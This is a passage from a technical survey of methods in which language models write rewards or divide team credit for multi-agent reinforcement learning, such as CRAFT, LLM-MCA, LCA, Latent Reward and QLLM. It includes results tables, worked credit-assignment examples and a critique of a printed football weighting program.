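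CRAFT has GPT-4o divide a task into stages, such as approaching a pot, gripping it and lifting it, and write a reward for each. The policy trained in one stage carries over to the next. If a policy fails, a vision-language model looks at the images and training curves and suggests changes. In one attempt at Lift, the reward for height was 80 times the height squared, or 0.2 at 5 cm. After the model's advice, it became 200 times the height, or 10 at 5 cm, and the arms lifted the pot.

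| Training method | Gate | Seesaw | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own reward | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Eureka | 83% | 15% | 41% |
| CRAFT's final reward, no stages | 15% | 25% | 8% |
| Stages, no reward revision | 28% | 22% | 25% |
| CRAFT | 78% | 59% | 95% |

Eureka's loop succeeded at Gate, where the robots mostly have to avoid each other, without any new mechanism for teams. It did much worse on tasks where both robots had to act correctly at the same moment, as in the earlier example of two robots lifting a table. CRAFT did better on those tasks, but its final rewards were of little use without the preceding stages.

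These averages include only the best three of five runs, which hides failures. Two of CRAFT's five runs on Seesaw never succeeded, so its average over all five is about 36%. On hardware, a Unitree Go1 and a Go2 passed through a gate in 13 of 20 attempts (65%), with a motion capture system supplying both robots' positions.

*ReMAC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is also close to Eureka's original domain. It evolves a population of reward functions for robots that handle objects together, and it considers both the team and the individual agents. The abstract reports better results than with human-designed rewards but gives no figures. The researchers also introduce a benchmark, ManiCraft, because they found existing ones poorly suited to such tasks.

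### Roles, dependence and team size

| System | Agents | Roles | What an agent needs from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| LERO | 2 or 3 | Same | Different landmarks, or directions to its own |
| PCRD | 100 | Same | Any truck going the same way at the same time |
| LAMARL | 30 simulated, 8 real | Same | Room to move |
| CRAFT | 2 | Same, except on the seesaw | A particular partner's help at the right moment |

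The results for 30 robots or 100 trucks don't show that generated rewards could coordinate 30 specialists, because the agents in these large teams depend less on any particular partner. A truck that misses one partner may find another, and a robot in a swarm can fill any free space. In Seesaw or Forced Coordination, nobody can replace a partner who does the wrong thing.

Unlike the Overcooked search, none of these systems uses the language model to write a different reward function for each role. LERO comes closest, but it applies the same individual reward formula to every agent. In a separate line of work that includes *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, the language model mainly divides credit among agents.

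No study here varies the number of agents while keeping the task fixed. LERO tests teams of two and three agents, but on different games. LAMARL used fewer robots in its real experiments than in simulation, but the sensing range and collision distance also differed. Urgun designed GARDEN for families of tasks in which the team's composition can change, but this does not measure the effect of team size. Su and colleagues proposed an experiment that would measure it, using teams of 2 to 50 agents.

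Team size should matter most when all agents share one reward. In a fleet of 100 trucks, if a truck with an average route joins an existing platoon for its whole journey, the share of the fleet's distance driven in platoons rises by only about one percentage point. The choices of the other 99 trucks can easily hide a change that small. LAMARL avoids this problem by rewarding each robot for its own surroundings. Its policy also receives 190 numbers whatever the size of the swarm, because it takes in at most six neighbours and 80 nearby points, so researchers could run one trained policy on 8, 30 or 100 robots without changing the network.

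## LLM-MCA, LCA and QLLM: dividing a team's reward among agents

LLM-MCA, LCA and QLLM, three methods from 2025, keep a team's existing reward and use a language model to divide credit for it among the agents. In LLM-MCA, the model reads recorded episodes and gives each agent a numerical share of the credit. LCA learns a reward from comparisons the model makes. In QLLM, the model writes a rule for dividing credit before training starts. All three report better results than standard multi-agent methods, but this doesn't show that the model divides credit correctly, because a team can also improve with an incorrect division.

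### LLM-MCA: a critic that reads the episode

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Nagpal, Dong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people watching a team often judge contributions better than existing algorithms do. Its critic is Gemma-7B, a small open model. The critic's prompt explains the game and warns about too few or too many agents joining a task.

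One test game is Spaceworld, in which two satellite robots, Alice and Bob, carry mirror segments to a space telescope. For each timestep, the critic receives data in this form:

```
observations = [alice, bob, goal_1, goal_2, mirror_1, mirror_2]  # positions
holding      = [bob_has_mirror, alice_has_mirror]
actions      = [bob_action, alice_action]                        # 0 is up, 1 is down ...
reward       = team reward
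```

It returns one number per robot, and the robots train on these numbers instead of the team reward. The paper prints a sample output from another game, in which agents collect apples and some apples need two agents. The sample covers nine timesteps:

```
alice_credit = [3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5]
bob_credit   = [2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5]
```

At the first timestep, Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 2. The critic's explanation is that Alice contributed slightly more in the later stages, when most of the reward arrived. This doesn't match the division, because both agents get the same numbers at every later timestep.

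The credits add up to 29, but the critic gives the final team reward as 11. This mismatch may not matter, because a parser normalises the numbers before training. The seven 1s in the middle could matter more, because the critic lists no achievement at those steps. Unless the normalisation removes the effect, a team that took longer would receive more credit.

Nagpal and colleagues compared LLM-MCA with QMIX, MAPPO and LICA, another method with a central critic, over five training runs each. In a warehouse game, where robots fetch shelves and see only the squares around them, LLM-MCA scored about ten times as high as MAPPO, which scored about ten times as high as QMIX. In the apple game, LLM-MCA scored well on every grid size, while QMIX's scores dropped sharply on larger grids. In Spaceworld, a collision destroys both robots and ends the episode with a score of zero. LLM-MCA did consistently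 well in this game, while the other methods succeeded in some runs and failed completely in others.

These gains are large, but the critic both divides credit among agents and rewards them for intermediate steps that earn nothing from the game. The other methods had to learn from the sparse team reward, so any reasonable dense reward might have beaten them. Giving every agent the average of the critic's numbers would separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such test.

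Calling the language model at every timestep is slow, so LLM-MCA can send a batch of episodes in one call. Nagpal and colleagues still list slowness as a limitation, though the robots don't need the critic once they are trained.

The sample above comes from an extension, LLM-TACA. The critic often based credit on an implicit plan, such as which agent should fetch which apple, and sharply cut an agent's credit for departing from it. LLM-TACA therefore gives agents the plan during training and gradually withdraws it so that they can later act without it.

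### LCA: comparisons instead of numbers

Language models are inconsistent when they have to put a number on something. LCA, the method in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, asks for rankings instead. The model compares transitions from one agent's viewpoint and picks the one that better serves the team's goal. A score Φᵢ for each agent i is then fitted to many such answers, and the agent receives the change in its score:

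γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s)

This is the potential-based form from Ng, Harada and Russell. To see why it tolerates contradictory answers, suppose the language model compares the states before and after a step ten times, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into scores. The difference between the two scores is then the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. The table leaves out discounting.

| Answers that prefer the later state | Reward for the step |
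|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 2.2 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.85 |
| 5 of 10 | 0 |
| 1 of 10 | −2.2 |

When the answers contradict each other, the two states get similar scores and the step earns almost no reward. The agent then learns only from the team reward, which is no worse than before.

This protection fails in the last row. The model is wrong nine times out of ten, so the agent gets a clear signal in the wrong direction, and asking the model more often makes the error more certain. According to the paper's abstract, teams trained with LCA learned faster and reached higher returns than teams trained with leading multi-agent methods.

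*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to teams of two to four simulated robots with cameras. At each step, a model that accepts images compares the camera views of two robots and decides which robot contributes more. It judges every pair in both orders, because the order of the images can affect the answer. A Bradley–Terry model turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and each robot's share is its potential. Robots can join or leave in the middle of a task because each comparison needs only two of them.

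The shares have a drawback for joint tasks. In the example of two robots lifting a table, each robot's share is one half whether both lift or both wait. The shaping reward is therefore zero in both cases, apart from the effect of discounting, so it can't lead them from waiting to lifting.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Four robots form six pairs, which means 12 comparisons per step. A million training steps would take 12 million comparisons if the model really judged every one.

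Wang and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons, the fitted scores approach the model's underlying preferences. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. More comparisons reduce noise, but they don't correct a bias in the model's preferences.

### Latent Reward: several scores and a learned total

In *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o writes code that scores behaviour on several aspects, usually five or six. For a humanoid that has to stand up, these include torso height, stability and motor effort. During training, a small neural network called the *decoder* learns how much each aspect is worth.

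The method is designed for tasks that give a single reward R at the end of an episode. If φ stands for the generated scores and f for the decoder, training minimises

(R − Σ f(φ(s, a)))²

The sum runs over all timesteps and, in a team, over all agents. Each agent then trains on its own f(φ(s, a)). The decoder can therefore correct GPT-4o when it picks sensible aspects but would have weighted them badly. Qu and colleagues also tested a version inspired by Eureka, in which the language model itself sets how the aspects relate to the reward, and this version did worse.

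Teams of 6, 15 and 30 agents had to cover a set of landmarks or catch faster prey. Latent Reward beat the other methods for dividing episode rewards, including STAS, on all six tasks. STAS uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result. Latent Reward also did about as well as training on the true reward for each agent at every step, and sometimes better. These games could have been in GPT-4o's training data, so the researchers also invented one in which three agents spread out to form a large triangle, and the method worked there too.

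This study also includes the control that LLM-MCA lacks. When every agent received the average of the agents' rewards at each step, performance dropped significantly. Dividing the reward among agents therefore helped beyond the effect of more frequent rewards.

It is less clear how accurately the reward was divided. In the landmark game with six agents, the generated scores had an average correlation of 0.50 with the true individual rewards, compared with 0.02 for the raw observations. In the game with prey, the average for the generated scores was only 0.12. These figures are for the scores before the decoder combines them. Qu and colleagues measured the error of the final rewards only for single robots.

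They also tested the method on StarCraft combat, where it beat the other methods for dividing episode rewards on three maps. But all units received the same reward, so the result concerns credit over time, not between agents.

GPT-4o writes five drafts and combines them into one, which takes only about six calls plus any repairs. Repairs were needed in the landmark game, where none of the functions ran until GPT-4o had seen the error messages.

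### QLLM: a credit rule written once

QMIX trains a network, the *mixing network*, to combine the agents' value estimates into one estimate for the team. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QLLM*, replace it with a short program:

Q_team = w₁(s)·Q₁ + w₂(s)·Q₂ + … + b(s)

Here Qᵢ is the value agent i's network estimates for its action, and the language model writes the code that computes the weights w and the constant b. When the team's estimate is wrong, training corrects each agent's network in proportion to that agent's weight. In the QLLM paper, the program combines value estimates and never outputs a score for an agent, although the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes it as calculating credit scores for recorded episodes.

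In QLLM, DeepSeek-R1 writes three programs in each of three rounds. Another language model instance, the evaluator, reads the code and picks one program per round. Unlike Eureka, QLLM trains no policies during this search. The search takes about a dozen language model calls, plus any for repairs, and QLLM makes no calls once training begins.

Li and colleagues tested QLLM with 2 to 25 agents on foraging, football, StarCraft and simple movement games. The seven baselines include QMIX and COMA but not VDN, and the paper reports that QLLM beat all of them on football, foraging and StarCraft. Its lead was especially clear with 15 and 25 agents, where mixing networks handled the large input poorly. On StarCraft, training took about 5.4 hours with QLLM, compared with about 9.1 with QMIX. Writing the code took about 15 minutes per round, so three rounds would take 45 minutes of the 3.7 hours saved.

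In the StarCraft tests, however, an expert had already decided much of how to divide the credit and put it in the prompt. According to the prompt, ranged units should attack while keeping their distance, units that do so should get more weight, and dead units must get a weight of zero. Without the evaluator and the extra drafts, QLLM did only slightly better than QMIX.

The formula's weights are fixed numbers in any given state, so QLLM, like VDN, can't represent the table game exactly when both robots choose at the same moment.

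### A football rule that doesn't do what it says

Li and colleagues print the complete program for a football exercise with three attackers and a goalkeeper against one defender and a goalkeeper. They present it as easy to interpret, with high credit for a player who carries the ball near the goal. In shortened form, it reads:

```
our_ball = argmax(possession) == 0

if our_ball and 0.19 < ball_to_goal < 0.99:
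    carrier = 10 * (1 - ball_to_goal)
if our_ball:
    other_players = 1 / (1 + player_to_goal)
else:
    every_player = 1 / (1 + player_to_ball)

weights = softmax(...)     # makes the weights add up to 1
```

In the prompt, `possession` is [0, 1, 0] when the team has the ball and [1, 0, 0] when nobody does. The first line checks whether the first entry is 1, so `our_ball` is true when nobody has the ball. When the team has it, the program treats the players as defenders. It also identifies the ball carrier from entries that the prompt marks as invalid.

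Suppose the carrier is 0.3 from the goal, two teammates are 0.2 from the ball and 0.3 from the goal, and the goalkeeper is at the other end of the pitch. The table shows each player's weight.

| Player | As the paper describes it | As the printed code calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Ball carrier | 99.5% | 31% |
| Each teammate | 0.2% | 26% |
| Goalkeeper | 0.1% | 17% |

If this is the program that ran, the team learned with almost equal credit for the three attackers and still beat the baselines. Equal credit might suit a passing exercise better than giving nearly all of it to the carrier. The evaluator missed the mistake, and training wouldn't necessarily have revealed it either, because the agents did well.

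### Judged credit and causal credit

A critic that reads a record of an episode gives *judged credit*, its assessment of who contributed. *Causal credit* is the difference that an agent's action made. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) measures causal credit as the expected difference between what happened and what would have happened if other actions had been taken. This requires information about events that didn't occur, which the record may not contain.

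Suppose two robots lift a box together. As with the table, the team gets 10 for a successful lift and loses 1 for each robot that lifts, so its reward is 8. The box may be heavy enough to need both robots, or light enough for one to lift alone.

| Box | Both lift | Only A lifts | Difference reward for B | Shapley value for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 8 | −1 | 9 | 4 |
| Light | 8 | 9 | −1 | 4 |

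The record is the same in both cases. Both robots lift, the box rises and the team earns 8. But B's help raised the team's reward by 9 with the heavy box and lowered it by 1 with the light one. A critic given only this record has no basis for telling the cases apart. It would also need the weight of the box or a record of a robot trying alone.

The last column shows that causal credit has more than one definition. The Shapley value adds the robots one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what B adds. With the heavy box, B adds −1 if it comes first and 9 if it comes second. With the light box, B adds 9 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so the average is 4 for both boxes. Shapley values always add up to the team's result, which makes them suitable for sharing a reward, but they don't show that one robot was unnecessary for the light box.

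MARS-RA has a theorem connecting its scores to Shapley values, but the theorem assumes that the model's preferences already match those values. Wang and colleagues say they don't expect this in practice. *LangMARL* (2026), a method for teams of language models, is less careful and describes its credits as "causal", although they come from a critic that reads the episode.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) cites a benchmark in which language models had to identify the step where a team of language-model agents went wrong. They picked the right step about 14% of the time. This figure can't be applied directly to judging robots, because the benchmark used long text records with a single correct step. Still, it gives little reason to assume that a model's explanation is correct because it is convincing.

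Prior knowledge can also help a critic identify what caused a reward. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that must find a hidden button to open a door, in a room that also has a light switch. The switch is easier to reach, so early on the light is usually on when the door opens. A method that learns only from outcomes may start rewarding the agent for turning on the light. A language model can use prior knowledge that lights don't open doors to leave the switch out of the reward code.

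### Checking the division

No study seems to have compared a language model's division of the reward with difference rewards calculated for the same situations. The LLM-MCA and QLLM papers judge the credit by how well the trained team performs. Qu and colleagues come closest with their correlations, but they used individual rewards set by the game's designers, which need not equal each agent's contribution.

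The comparison would take fairly little compute in a simulator. Researchers could save 100 moments from a two-robot game, replace one robot's action with waiting, and let the episode continue. Ten repeats for each robot at each moment would make 2,000 continuations. *Causal Agent Replay* uses similar reruns for language-model agents and points out that later random events can obscure the effect of one step. A simulator can reduce this problem by using the same random numbers for the original action and for waiting.

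*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compares plain averaging, difference rewards and Shapley-style estimates as ways to divide a team's reward among language models that reason together. It recommends difference rewards as the default when precision and efficiency matter because they need only one counterfactual per agent.

Any such check would have to be repeated during training, because causal credit changes as the agents learn, as it does for passing an onion in Forced Coordination. The methods differ in how they handle this:

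- **LLM-MCA** judges each new batch of episodes, so its credit can follow the agents' behaviour. It can also change for no good reason, since the model may score the same action differently next time.
- **Latent Reward** keeps the generated code fixed, but the decoder continues to learn from new episodes.
- **QLLM** never changes its weights. Only the agents' own estimates adapt.

Credit that closely follows the agents' actual behavior doesn't always help them learn. If robot A lifts the table while B waits, A's difference reward is −1, which is correct but trains A to stop lifting. A critic that accounts for the table needing two robots might reward A and penalize B. That reward is wrong as causal credit because A's attempt achieved nothing, but it encourages A to keep lifting until B learns to help.
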